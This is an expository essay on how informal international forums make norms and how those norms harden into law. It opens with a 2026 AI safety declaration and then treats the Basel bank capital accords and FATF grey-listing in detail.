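# Informal international forums and the making of frontier AI norms

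## What informal forums are and why governments use them

An informal international forum is a body in which officials, companies or experts agree on norms without a treaty, or without the power to bind anyone. Governments have used such forums for decades to coordinate rules on banking, exports and manufactured goods, and they now use them for artificial intelligence. On 9 November 2026, nine governments, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed a declaration in Paris on the safety of advanced AI. The United States and China did not sign. The companies promised, among other things, to disclose the known risks of their models and to build mechanisms for shutting them down (Government.nl, *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security*, 2026). The declaration has no ratification clause and creates no court or agency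 to enforce it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a French safety group's complaint that it lacks teeth. The complaint is fair today, but texts that banks and manufacturers now have to follow once lacked enforcement too, so the declaration could still become binding.

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and by extension the few companies that develop them. A general-purpose model can write software, answer questions and carry out tasks in many fields, whereas older systems did one job. Models stop being frontier models as more capable ones are released. American companies, above all Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, develop the strongest models. Their competitors include Meta and xAI in the United States, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot in China, and Mistral in France. There are few enough developers to meet in one room, but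 not all of them signed in Paris, and Google is not among the signatories. The signatories were most concerned about misuse, for instance in cyberattacks or in making chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and about the loss of human control over the models.

### Treaties, soft law and hardening

A treaty is a written agreement between states that binds them under international law, usually after each state has approved the text at home, a step called ratification. In the United States, this requires the approval of two thirds of the Senate. But American presidents also conclude internationally binding agreements without that vote, as Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2014) point out in *When Structures Become Shackles*.

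Soft law covers commitments, principles and standards that are meant to guide conduct but are not legally binding. A norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, about how a group ought to behave. A standard is a norm precise enough for an outsider to check whether a given bank, product or AI model meets it. The norm "developers should test their models for dangerous abilities" would become a standard if it specified the tests and the result that counts as a pass.

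Scholars disagree about where soft law begins. *Hard vs. Soft Law* (Shaffer and Pollack, 2010) surveys the debate. Legal positivists separate binding texts from non-binding ones, and some deny that non-binding texts are law at all. Constructivists, who study how states come to share expectations, reply that this division is misleading because even domestic statutes differ in how much they change behaviour. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) instead rates arrangements on three scales: obligation (whether they legally bind), precision (how exactly they prescribe conduct) and delegation (whether a third party, such as a court, may interpret and apply them). The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property rates high on all three. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere is binding and quite precise, but gives almost no authority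 to third parties. The Group of Seven (G7), a club of large industrial democracies, rates low on all three, and technical standards rate high only on precision.

These scales distinguish properties that the word "soft" lumps together. A standards committee publishes a precise text, so a legislature that wants to use it only has to make it obligatory. A leaders' communiqué gives the legislature much less to work with. Pauwelyn and colleagues object to the word "soft" altogether. They argue that norms for the internet, medical devices and finance come out of strict procedures, and that the people who write them expect closer compliance than many treaties get. On this view, the pressing questions about such norms are accountability and legitimacy, because the norms work.

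Hardening is the process by which a non-binding text becomes binding, through law, regulation, a treaty clause, contract or economic pressure. Abbott and colleagues give the example of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was explicitly aspirational. States later wrote much of its content into the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which binds those that join it.

### Four kinds of forum

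Informal forums differ mainly in who sits in them, and that in turn limits what they can produce.

| Kind of forum | Members | Output | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders' club, such as the G7 or G20 | Heads of government and ministers of selected states | Communiqués, declarations, agreed principles | No founding treaty; commitments are political |
| Regulator network, such as the Basel Committee of bank supervisors | National regulators | Common standards and guidelines | No treaty; each regulator applies the text under its own domestic powers |
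| Standards body, such as ISO or Europe's CEN-CENELEC | National standards organisations, with experts (many from industry) on the committees | Technical standards | Often a private association; use is voluntary unless a law or contract demands it |
| Convening forum, such as the World Economic Forum | Companies, with invited officials, academics and others | Reports, initiatives, private and public meetings | Private organisation; takes no binding decisions |

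Political scientists often study a much narrower class of forums. *Cooperation under Autonomy* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2020) defines an informal intergovernmental organisation as a group of three or more states that meets repeatedly at a high level, with explicit shared expectations but no treaty or permanent secretariat. This definition includes leaders' clubs but excludes the World Economic Forum, whose primary members are not states, and networks of officials too junior to commit their governments politically. It counts central bank governors as high-level and bank supervisors as technocrats, although *Informal Intergovernmental Organizations (IIGOs)* (Vabulas and Snidal, 2011) had used the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision as an example of the type.

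Pauwelyn and colleagues define "informal international lawmaking" more broadly, as cooperation between public authorities that departs from tradition in at least one of three ways: it happens outside a traditional international organisation, the participants are regulators or agencies rather than diplomats, or the result is not a treaty or other recognised source of international law. This definition includes the regulator networks. *The International Legal Form and Status of Informal International Lawmaking Bodies*, a chapter from the same line of research, treats them as a separate type, "harmonization networks", in which national authorities align their rules or set common standards.

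Some well-known bodies do not fit neatly into any such scheme. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a Paris-based organisation of mostly rich countries, rests on a treaty signed in 1960, has a large permanent staff and can take decisions that bind its members. But when its council adopted principles on AI in 2019, it used a recommendation, which is soft law and binds nobody. This mixture of formal organisation and soft law is common. Pauwelyn and colleagues note that the World Health Organization produced its first treaty, on tobacco, only in 2003, puts that treaty into practice largely through non-binding guidelines, and used non-binding strategies again for diet and alcohol. For the study of hardening, the status of the text matters more than that of the body, so the OECD's AI principles belong beside those of the G7.

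ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, is hard to classify because it mixes public and private elements. It is a private association under Swiss law, but its members are national standards bodies, some of which are government agencies and others private. Pauwelyn, Wessel and Wouters (2011) include private participants in their definition of informal international lawmaking but exclude cooperation among private actors alone. ISO therefore qualifies only because some of its members are public. Governments do not have to adopt its standards, which numbered more than 19,000 by 2014, up from fewer than 10,000 in 2000.

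No treaty obliges the states in the Wassenaar Arrangement to control exports, but their agreements lead to national rules that bind companies. About forty participating states agree on lists of weapons and of civilian technologies with military uses whose export they will control. Each state then puts the lists into its own export regulations, and a company that ships a listed item without a licence breaks the law. Vabulas and Snidal describe a close relative, the Missile Technology Control Regime, whose 35 members follow a common export policy without a legal duty to do so. Wassenaar falls outside their pure type of informal organization because it has a small secretariat in Vienna. Its working method is closest to that of a regulator network.

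The last hard case is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American securities brokers. It is usually called a self-regulatory organisation, and it is not an informal forum. It can look like a private standards body because industry funds it and helps to run it, but it works within one country, a federal statute backs its rules, and a public agency supervises it. Brokers must obey FINRA's rules from the day they take effect, so the rules need no later step to become binding.

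### Why governments choose informality

Treaty-making has slowed while informal bodies have multiplied. Pauwelyn and colleagues counted 34 to 37 new multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General in each decade from the 1950s to the 1990s, 20 in the 2000s, and none in 2011, 2012 or 2013. The zero for 2013 looks doubtful, since the same article mentions the Arms Trade Treaty, which the UN General Assembly adopted that April. States have since concluded other large treaties, including the Paris Agreement on climate. American presidents also sent fewer treaties to the Senate, with 210 in the 1990s and 136 in the following decade.

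Over a similar period, according to Manulak and Snidal's *The Supply of Informal International Governance*, the number of informal intergovernmental organisations rose from 27 in 1990 to over 140, while formal ones rose only from 320 to 340. The figure of 140 seems to include every such body ever founded. Vabulas and Snidal's dataset holds 149 informal organisations founded since 1815, but only 94 were still purely informal in 2017; the others had ceased to exist or had acquired a treaty, a secretariat or both. With 94 informal organisations and 340 formal ones, the informal share is a little over a fifth. Roger and Rowan (2023), in *The New Terrain of Global Governance*, count any organisation founded by a non-binding instrument as informal and put the share at a third. The direction of change is the same on all of these counts. The figures based on Vabulas and Snidal's narrower definition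 leave out standards bodies, convening forums and networks of middle-ranking regulators, which are three of the four kinds in the table.

The literature offers several reasons why governments may prefer informal agreements to binding ones. The most straightforward is that treaties have to pass through parliaments. In December 2012 the US Senate rejected the UN convention on the rights of people with disabilities, after critics objected to foreign officials making American law. Some governments avoid treaties as a matter of policy. German ministries must check, before they negotiate a treaty, whether something short of one would do, and under Canada's guidelines a non-binding instrument is often preferable for routine or technical matters. Many of the agencies that now work across borders, such as financial regulators and city governments, also have no legal power to conclude a treaty. Pauwelyn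 and colleagues suspect, too, that fewer new treaties are needed, because existing ones already cover most large subjects and much of the remaining work is filling in detail, which treaty bodies themselves do through non-binding decisions.

For technical subjects, the most important reason to use informal forums is speed. Rules based on expert knowledge have to change as that knowledge does, and treaties are slow to amend. Vabulas and Snidal add that rapid political and technological change makes it hard to settle on formal commitments, and that security crises require quick responses from shifting coalitions. Manulak and Snidal explain the growth of informal forums by the falling cost of communication. In November 1866 a 780-word telegram from Washington to France cost $19,540.50, three times the yearly salary of the Secretary of State who sent it. At such prices it made sense to keep diplomats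 and experts together at a permanent headquarters. Now heads of government can agree on a general direction among themselves, and their ministries can work out the details directly with their counterparts abroad, largely bypassing the foreign ministries. This explains the link between leaders' clubs and regulator networks well, but it explains the absence of treaties less well, since cheaper communication makes treaties easier to negotiate too.

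Informal bodies also make it easier to keep secrets. Formal organisations have come under growing pressure to publish what they do, whereas an informal group typically need not record votes or leave a paper trail. Vabulas and Snidal found that 32 per cent of informal organisations deal mainly with security, against 4 per cent of formal ones. They also take the number of informal bodies on nuclear matters as evidence against the view that strong formal organisations protect sensitive information best. The inference is reasonable but indirect, because a wish to protect sovereignty would produce much the same pattern as a wish for secrecy.

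The last reason is that informal arrangements are easy to leave, which protects sovereignty. Abbott and colleagues observe that weakly legalised arrangements are common where states contest the norm and guard their autonomy, because nothing stronger would be acceptable. *Soft Pooling* (Abbott and Biersteker, 2024) describes how governments in such arrangements take decisions together without creating legal obligations or handing authority to an international body. The Proliferation Security Initiative, which the United States launched in 2003 to intercept shipments connected with weapons of mass destruction, lets each country decide case by case whether to take part, and its membership has grown sevenfold. Even so, only 19 of the 149 informal organisations in the dataset, or 13 per cent, have ended without a successor, compared with 34 per cent of formal organisations founded since 1815.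 Informal organisations are younger on average and have had less time to fail, so the gap is probably smaller than it looks.

These reasons apply to governments in general, but some gain more than others. The members of the former G8 each belong to between 47 and 59 informal organisations, more than any other state, while two thirds of all states belong to fewer than 20. The members of a small club can also choose whom to invite. Vabulas and Snidal noted in 2011 that a state may use an informal body to prevent the creation of a formal one it would dislike, and Shaffer and Pollack argue that states often promote soft law in order to weaken existing hard law. They expect hard and soft law to reinforce each other where powerful states agree, and to work against each other where those states disagree about policy.

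### How a non-binding text hardens

A forum seldom becomes a treaty organisation. Of the 149 bodies in the dataset of Vabulas and Snidal, 15 acquired a treaty, and full formalisation took more than twenty years on average. Texts travel more easily than the bodies that write them. There are five routes:

- Legislation: a parliament copies the text into a statute, or passes a statute that refers to it.
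- Regulation: an agency uses powers it already has to write the text into its rules, licences or inspections.
- Treaty clause: states conclude a treaty that requires them to follow the text or to base their own rules on it.
- Contract: a buyer, lender or insurer makes compliance a condition of doing business.
- Economic pressure: investors, banks or other governments make it costly to ignore the text, although no law demands compliance.

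The fifth route fits the definition only loosely. A text that only markets enforce stays at the bottom of Abbott and colleagues' obligation scale, because no court could hold anyone to it. But whether the text is legally binding matters little to a country that would lose foreign credit by ignoring it. Hardening can also harm the forum where the text began. Shaffer and Pollack argue that once a soft text has consequences in another regime, delegates who used to share information and seek consensus begin to bargain strategically, and the forum loses some of the flexibility that drew governments to it.

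## How bank regulators' agreements became law

Bank capital rules are the classic case of informal agreements becoming binding through regulation. Supervisors from the main financial centres agree on a text in Basel, then write it into rules that banks in their own countries must obey. They have published three agreements, known as Basel I (1988), Basel II (2004) and Basel III (2010, completed in 2017). The United States, the EU and the United Kingdom are still putting the last parts of Basel III into force.

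The central bank governors of the Group of Ten (G10), a set of rich industrial countries, created the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision at the end of 1974. That June, the West German authorities had closed Bankhaus Herstatt, a Cologne bank that had lost heavily on currency bets. They closed it at the end of the German business day, after other banks had paid it Deutschmarks in Frankfurt but before it had paid them the dollars it owed in New York. Goodhart (2011), in his history of the Committee's early years, finds that the governors were mainly worried about that collapse, the turmoil it caused in currency markets, and whether international capital flows could last. The Bank for International Settlements, which the central banks own and which hosts the Committee, announced the new body in *CB Governors of the Group-of-Ten countries and of Switzerland* (1975) as a standing committee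 of experts, chaired by George Blunden of the Bank of England. The Committee had been meeting for more than thirty years by the time of the 2008 financial crisis, though some recent commentary treats it as a response to that crisis.

The Basel Committee's first paper, the Concordat of 1975, dealt only with how home and host countries should divide the supervision of a bank's foreign branches and subsidiaries. Capital became the main subject in the 1980s, when Latin American governments could not repay their loans. According to the Committee's own history, members feared that the capital ratios of the big international banks were falling while risks rose. The Committee expanded in 2009 and now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

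### From committee text to binding rule

Under the Basel Committee's *Charter*, the Committee's decisions have no legal force, but members commit to carrying them out. Specialists from the member institutions draft a standard, and the Committee adopts it by consensus. The Committee asks a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision to endorse major decisions. Members are supposed to send officials senior enough to commit their institutions.

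Before it adopts a standard, the Committee must publish a draft and invite written comments, normally for 90 days. It also meets interested parties and discusses its proposals with supervisors from other countries, as it explains in *Policy development*. Consultation can change the draft. In 1988 the Committee had two options for the treatment of foreign borrowers, and it chose the one that banks in the G10 countries overwhelmingly preferred.

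Each member then makes its own domestic rule. The 1988 Accord let each country decide how, because some supervisors could change their capital rules on their own authority and others needed legislation. American agencies could act without new legislation because the International Lending Supervision Act of 1983 had given them the power to set minimum capital levels. In 1989 the four federal agencies that supervised banks and savings institutions issued the Accord as binding rules (*General Risk-Based Capital Rules* describes the sequence). The European Community had to legislate. In 1989 it adopted directives that defined bank capital and set the required ratio, which member states wrote into national law. Since 2014 the EU has used a regulation, which binds banks directly.

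When the European Community wrote the Basel Committee's agreement into law, the agreement became binding and applied to more banks. The Committee had written it for banks with significant international business, but Community law covered credit institutions generally. Even a rural savings bank that had never lent abroad had to meet a standard that central bankers had designed for its largest competitors.

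Once the rule exists, the national supervisor enforces it like any other. Under a 1991 American statute, a bank whose capital ratio falls below 8 per cent must file a plan to restore its capital and faces limits on its growth. If its tangible equity drops to 2 per cent of its assets, the authorities generally have to close it or take it over within 90 days. Banks must therefore follow the Basel standards as written into national law, though governments remain free to depart from them.

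The Committee's only check on governments is peer review. Since 2012, teams drawn from other members have compared each jurisdiction's rules with the Basel text and published a grade: compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. By the end of 2016 they had reviewed every member's risk-based capital rules. A bad grade carries no penalty, but many jurisdictions amended their rules during their reviews.

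The path from agreement to law depends on the officials who agree on the text in Basel also running the agencies that issue or draft the rules at home. Leaders' clubs lack this feature.

### What the 1988 Accord required

A bank's capital is, roughly, the money its shareholders have put in plus the profits it has kept. Losses fall on this money first, so a bank with more capital can lose more before its depositors and other creditors lose money. The Basel Committee's *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988), the text of Basel I, set minimum capital at 8 per cent of risk-weighted assets, which banks had to reach by the end of 1992. At least half of this minimum had to be core capital, meaning equity and published reserves. The rest could include weaker items, such as long-term debt that is repaid only after other debts.

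The word "risk-weighted" does most of the work in this rule. A supervisor multiplies each asset by a weight of 0, 10, 20, 50 or 100 per cent, according to the type of borrower, and applies the 8 per cent to the result:

required capital = 8% × risk weight × amount lent

| Claim of $100 million on | Risk weight | Capital required |
|---|---|---|
| A government in the OECD group | 0% | none |
| A bank in the OECD group, any maturity | 20% | $1.6 million |
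| A bank outside the group, up to one year | 20% | $1.6 million |
| Home owners, secured by mortgage | 50% | $4 million |
| A private company | 100% | $8 million |
| A bank outside the group, more than one year | 100% | $8 million |

A bank that holds $100 million each of company loans, mortgages and OECD government bonds has assets of $300 million but risk-weighted assets of $150 million. It needs $12 million of capital, of which $6 million must be core capital. If it sells the company loans and uses the money to buy more government bonds, its total assets stay at $300 million but the capital requirement drops to $4 million.

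The weights therefore changed the relative profitability of different kinds of lending. Suppose that company loans and mortgages each earn $1 million a year on $100 million, after costs. The company loans return 12.5 per cent on the capital they tie up, and the mortgages return 25 per cent. The rule drew no distinctions among company loans. Lending $100 million to the safest multinational required the same $8 million of capital as lending it to a firm close to bankruptcy, so a bank with scarce capital had a reason to shed the safe, low-margin loans and keep the risky ones.

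Promises to lend also counted. The Committee treated a commitment of more than a year as a loan of half its size, so an 18-month, $100 million credit line for a company needed $4 million of capital. A commitment of up to a year counted as zero, so banks soon began to offer companies 364-day credit lines, renewable every year.

The Committee called the weights "broad-brush judgements" and warned against using them to price loans. Their simplicity also had a political advantage, since a rule with five weights was easy to copy into national law and easy for other countries to check.

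### How the weights favoured the Committee's own circle

The Basel Committee had considered two ways to treat foreign borrowers. One would have separated domestic from foreign claims. The other, which it chose, favoured a defined group of countries made up of the full members of the OECD and any country with a special lending arrangement linked to the IMF's General Arrangements to Borrow. Banks argued that the risk of a borrower being unable to obtain foreign currency varies too much between countries for a single "foreign" class. The Committee gave most weight to the fact that seven of its twelve countries belonged to the European Community, which was committed to treating claims on all its members alike, so a domestic/foreign split would have worked differently inside and outside the Community.

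Those reasons are respectable, but all twelve countries on the Committee were OECD members, so banks needed no capital against loans to any of their governments. Governments outside the OECD got a zero weight only for debts in their own currency that the lending bank had funded in that currency. OECD membership was also a poor proxy for creditworthiness. Turkey, which had rescheduled its foreign debts around 1980, was a member, and Singapore was not. A bank needed no capital to hold $100 million of the Turkish government's dollar bonds, but would have needed $8 million to hold the same amount of US dollar bonds issued by Singapore's government. In 1994 the Committee partly corrected this by excluding from the favored group, for five years, any country that rescheduled its government debt.

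The rule on loans to banks has the most serious alleged consequences. The Committee wanted to protect the market in which banks lend to each other for short periods, so it gave all bank claims of up to one year a 20 per cent weight, wherever the borrower was. Beyond a year, only banks in the OECD group kept that weight. A two-year loan of $100 million to a Thai bank required the lender to hold $6.4 million more capital than a one-year loan. If shareholders expected a 15 per cent return and the lender could otherwise have borrowed the money at 5 per cent, the extra capital cost it $640,000 a year, or 0.64 percentage points on the loan. It was cheaper to lend for a year and renew, which left the Thai bank dependent on the lender's willingness to renew.

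The economist Dani Rodrik thinks that this encouragement of short-term borrowing may have played a part in the Asian financial crisis of 1997, when foreign banks refused to renew such loans. Ortino quotes this view with approval in *The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the Post-crisis International Governance*. Bank for International Settlements data broadly fit it, since about two thirds of foreign banks' claims on Thailand and South Korea in mid-1997 were due within a year. But Indonesia fits badly. Companies there, which carried a 100 per cent weight at every maturity, owed about two thirds of the foreign bank debt, yet almost 60 per cent of the country's total was short-term. When South Korea joined the OECD in December 1996, the weight on long-term loans to its banks fell from 100 to 20 per cent, but the short-term share had barely moved six months later. Six months is a short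 time for a test, however, and Korean regulations had also made short-term foreign borrowing easier than long-term. The weights pushed lenders towards short maturities, but they were probably not the main cause of so much short-term lending.

### How widely and how faithfully countries adopted the accords

By September 1993 the Committee could confirm that all G10 banks with material international business met Basel I's minimum capital ratio. The Accord also spread far beyond the G10. The usual estimate is that more than 100 countries eventually adopted it, though this counts partial and loosely enforced versions. A working group of the Committee found in 1999 that the average capital ratio at major G10 banks had risen from 9.3 per cent in 1988 to 11.2 per cent in 1996. Some of that increase came from banks moving into assets with low risk weights, so it overstates the gain in safety.

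Basel II replaced the distinction between OECD members and other countries with credit ratings and let large banks calculate many of their own risk weights with internal models, an approach the Committee had already allowed for trading losses in 1996. Banks lobbied hard for it. The EU applied Basel II to all its banks by 2008, while the United States made it compulsory only for its largest banks, none of which had finished the trial period when the financial crisis came. Ortino argues that the standards contributed to the crisis by setting requirements too low and trusting banks to judge their own risks. But American banks failed under the older rules, so Basel II cannot fully explain the crisis.

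Basel III raised the minimum capital requirement and narrowed what counts towards it. A bank now needs common equity, the most reliable kind of capital, equal to 4.5 per cent of its risk-weighted assets, plus a buffer of 2.5 per cent. If it uses the buffer, it must restrict dividends and bonuses. It must also keep its total borrowing within a limit that ignores risk weights, and hold enough cash and saleable assets to last through 30 days of stress. The 2017 additions include an "output floor". If the standard weights give a bank $100 million of risk-weighted assets and its own model gives $60 million, the bank must use $72.5 million.

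The peer reviewers gave most members, including China, Japan, Canada and Switzerland, their top grade for the first round of Basel III. In 2014 they rated the United States largely compliant and the EU materially non-compliant, partly because EU law exempted most derivatives with non-financial companies from a new capital charge. The EU has kept the exemption, and European banks went on trading with the rest of the world much as before. Ortino explains that because the standards are not binding, a government that departs from them faces no formal penalty, and domestic interests prevail more easily.

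The 2017 package has tested the system harder. In July 2023 American agencies proposed rules that, by their estimate, would have raised the common equity requirements of affected banks by 16 per cent. After heavy opposition, the Federal Reserve outlined a milder version in 2024, with a 9 per cent increase for the largest banks (both figures are from EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*, 2026). Neither became law. In March 2026 the agencies began what *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026), a memo by the law firm Simpson Thacher, calls a second full attempt. Another firm's analysis, Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026), describes the new version as considerably more favourable to most banks. Michelle Bowman, the Fed's head of supervision, told her colleagues that it would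 bring the country "closer to fulfilling" its Basel commitment (Federal Reserve, 2026). On 1 December 2026 she told Congress that she expected a final vote by the end of the month (Schroeder, *Fed set to finalize 'Basel' bank capital rules by end of year*, 2026).

The EU has applied the rest of the package since January 2025, with some transitional discounts, but it has twice postponed the rules on market risk (the risk of losses on a bank's trading positions). In *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III market risk rules*, the European Commission blames delays in other major jurisdictions, which it feared would put EU banks at a disadvantage. The Commission acknowledges that the second postponement, to 1 January 2027, used up its legal power to delay. On 4 June 2026 it adopted an act that lets banks apply a multiplier for three years to cancel increases in required capital under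 the new rules, according to MLex's *Bank-specific multiplier to offset Basel III rules put forward by EU Commission* (2026). Under such an act, the EU formally adopts the Basel rule but suspends much of its effect. The European Parliament and member governments had three months to object and could ask for three more.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, published Britain's final Basel 3.1 rules, *PS1/26* (2026), in January 2026. They apply from 1 January 2027, but banks that use their own models for market risk have until 2028 (Regulation Tomorrow, *Implementation of Basel 3.1*, 2026). The PRA had held back earlier because it did not know when the Americans would act (ORX, *Prudential Regulation Authority confirms final Basel 3.1 rules*). The same source lists Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan, South Africa and Switzerland among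 the countries that have already implemented Basel 3.1. Small differences between countries' versions of the standard can matter. Experts cited in Wilkes's *PRA struggles to follow Fed’s FRTB modelling moves* (2026) think minor changes in the American version give banks more reason to use their own models than they have in Britain.

### Why governments agreed on the Accord, and why others copied it

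Ethan Kapstein's *Resolving the Regulator's Dilemma* (1989) explains the Accord as the supply of a shared good. A supervisor who raises capital requirements makes the country's banks safer but costlier to run, and they lose business to foreign competitors. Each supervisor would prefer high standards everywhere, but none wants to move alone. A common minimum solves this problem, and the debt crisis had persuaded supervisors that they needed one. Kapstein did not think shared interest was enough, and he also stressed the power of the United States and Britain, which announced a joint capital standard in January 1987 and left the others to decide whether to join.

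*Redistributive Cooperation* (1998), by Thomas Oatley and Robert Nabors, treats that power as central. In their account, American politicians wanted to shift costs to foreign banks. In 1983 the administration asked Congress for more money for the IMF, which voters saw as a bailout of banks that had lent recklessly to Latin America. Congress wanted stricter capital rules in return. American banks objected that this would put them at a disadvantage against Japanese banks, which held much less capital, so Congress told the agencies to press other countries to strengthen their banks too. The pact with Britain then carried an implied threat that banks from countries that stayed out might lose access to New York and London.

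The sequence of events supports Oatley and Nabors. Years of discussion in Basel had produced no agreement, but the whole Committee had a draft within a year of the pact. The Accord's stated aims also include reducing "an existing source of competitive inequality", which in practice meant raising requirements for banks that had been holding less capital. A purely technical effort to make banks safe would also have been unlikely to produce so many national exceptions. One was plainly for Japan, whose banks held large portfolios of shares that they had bought cheaply decades earlier. A bank that had paid ¥100 billion for shares now worth ¥300 billion could count 45 per cent of the ¥200 billion gain, or ¥90 billion, as supplementary capital.

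That concession is also a problem for the cost-shifting account, because it spared the banks that were supposed to bear the cost. John Wagster, in *Impact of the 1988 Basle Accord on International Banks* (1996), found that shareholders in Japanese banks gained about 32 per cent around the main announcements. If investors were right, the Accord did not remove the Japanese advantage. This is stronger evidence about the result than about the motive, since American negotiators may have wanted more than they got. Tokyo share prices then fell by more than half between the end of 1989 and 1992, which wiped out much of the concession's value, but no negotiator could have planned on that.

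Neither account explains why dozens of countries copied the text when they had no seat in Basel and nobody had threatened them in 1987. Beth Simmons, in *The International Politics of Harmonization* (2001), points to market pressure. A bank that wants to borrow abroad has to convince lenders that it is sound. An 8 per cent ratio became the accepted sign of that, so regulators in smaller financial centres had their own reasons to adopt the standard. She contrasts this with rules against money laundering, where a country can attract business by being lax and the leading centres have to apply political pressure.

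The breadth of adoption supports Simmons, since the Committee could not compel outsiders to adopt its standards, but the quality of adoption supports Simmons less. Andrew Walter's *Governing Finance* (2008), a study of East Asian countries after the 1997 crisis, found that several adopted international standards on paper while supervisors tolerated breaches. Markets seem to have rewarded countries more reliably for announcing standards than for following them. Foreign regulators also applied some of the pressure. From 1991, American law made the quality of home supervision a condition for foreign banks that wanted to open branches. Market pressure thus explains the spread of the 8 per cent figure well, but only partly explains what banks did in practice.

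For the large jurisdictions it explains little, as the EU's bad grade in 2014 showed. Since 2017 their decisions have been driven by the dilemma that Kapstein described, this time without anyone to resolve it. The Commission and the PRA both delayed because the United States had not acted, and neither wanted its own banks to bear a cost that American banks did not. In 1987 the United States, which had the largest financial market, wanted a common minimum and pressed the others to accept it. When it hesitated over the 2017 package, the two other major trading centres, the EU and the UK, held back, even though the Committee's text and its members' promises had not changed.

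## How a public list of non-compliant countries enforces voluntary standards

The Basel Committee grades its members' rules, but a bad grade has few consequences for a government. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an informal forum that sets anti-money-laundering standards, also grades countries and publishes a list of those that fall furthest short. It has no treaty and no power to punish anyone. Governments still rewrite their banking and criminal laws to get off the list or stay off it, mostly because they expect foreign banks to shun listed countries. Banks may not do so on a large scale, though those governments tend to assume they do.

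The G7 countries, the European Commission and eight other countries set up FATF in 1989 (Lagarda and Verastegui 2026, *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*). They gave it a year to study how to stop drug traffickers from laundering their profits, which means disguising them as legitimate money. They then kept extending the mandate, and in 2019 made it open-ended without adopting a treaty. FATF added terrorist financing to its work after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later the financing of weapons of mass destruction. It has about forty members. Nine regional bodies, whose members have promised to follow the same standards, bring its network to more than 200 jurisdictions (FATF 2026), so most of these countries apply rules that others wrote.

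Under the 40 standards, called the Recommendations, governments should criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to identify their customers and report suspicious transactions, and find out who really owns companies.

### How a country gets on and off the list

Countries in the network undergo a "mutual evaluation". A team of officials and experts from other countries compares the country's laws with the Recommendations, then visits to question ministries, prosecutors and banks. For each Recommendation, the team rates the laws as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. It also rates 11 outcomes, which Fracassi, Lee and Roukny (2025) describe as measures of how effective enforcement is. One outcome is whether the country confiscates criminals' money.

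Poor ratings make a country a candidate for listing. In the previous round of evaluations, a country qualified with 20 failing grades (partially compliant or non-compliant) on the 40 Recommendations, or with "low" ratings on six of the 11 outcomes. It then had an observation period, normally a year, to fix its worst faults. If it made too little progress, FATF asked its government for a high-level political commitment to an action plan with deadlines. A country that gives this commitment goes on the list of "jurisdictions under increased monitoring", which almost everyone calls the grey list.

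The black list is for countries with the most serious failings, typically those that do not cooperate or that leave their action plans undone for years. *International cooperation* (2026), a summary by Finland's financial supervisor, Finanssivalvonta, lists North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. FATF asks governments to have banks make extra checks on business with Myanmar. It asks them to close branches of North Korean banks and end correspondent relationships, the accounts through which banks make payments for each other across borders. Among other things, FATF, which has no treaty of its own, wants Iran to ratify and apply two UN conventions, on organised crime and terrorist financing. Iran reported on its ratification in January 2026, and FATF objected that Iran's reservations were too broad.

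FATF's members, who meet three times a year, remove a country from the grey list once they agree that it has completed its plan and reviewers have visited to confirm this. In June 2026 they removed Algeria and Namibia and added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq.

Monaco went through the whole procedure in less than four years. In December 2022 Moneyval, the Council of Europe's regional body, adopted an evaluation that found serious weaknesses, notably in prosecuting launderers and seizing their assets. Between July 2023 and February 2024 Monaco passed laws that amended its main anti-money-laundering act, from 2009, and replaced its financial intelligence office with a new authority that also supervises banks and other firms. FATF still put Monaco on the grey list in June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026). The action plan for Monaco called for more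 requests to foreign authorities to seize criminal assets, heavier penalties, and more prosecutors and investigating judges.

The new authority grew from about 20 staff to nearly 80 in four years, and suspicious-transaction reports rose by an average of 10 per cent between 2023 and 2025 (NEWS.MC). In June 2026 the reforms got a preliminary pass, subject to a visit (Tanti, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*, 2026). FATF removed Monaco from the list on 30 October (HelloMonaco, *Principality Secures Exit from FATF Grey List*, 2026). Monaco passed those statutes before FATF listed it, so the threat of listing was enough to change the law. After the listing, Monaco mainly increased funding, staff and enforcement.

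### Why banks react to the list

FATF does not ask for extra checks on customers from grey-listed countries, and it warns against cutting off whole classes of customers. National authorities give the list more weight. Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026) reports that after the October 2026 meeting, the US Treasury's financial crimes unit said American banks should consider FATF's stance on listed countries when they review their risk policies. In *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement on list of Jurisdictions* (2026), the securities regulator of the Bahamas encouraged firms to include grey-listing in their risk assessments.

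The European Commission copies most grey-listed countries onto its own list of high-risk countries, and European banks must then apply extra checks. It added Monaco in June 2025. The EU list covers only non-members, so it did not include Bulgaria, which was on the grey list until October 2026. The grey list therefore has indirect legal force for banks in the EU, and the law requires part of what looks like a free market response.

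The rest comes from the banks' fear of their own supervisors, as the political scientist Julia Morse explained in a talk at the UCLA Burkle Center on her book *The Bankers' Blacklist*. Banks have a legal duty to examine riskier customers more closely, and regulators fine those that neglect it. Fines for failures of this kind came to nearly $2 billion in 2021. The rules do not spell out which customers are risky, so banks rely heavily on the customer's country, and FATF's list is a simple, credible signal that fits easily into their scoring models. FATF has no sanctions of its own (Zerden 2022, *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*), so it depends on these private decisions.

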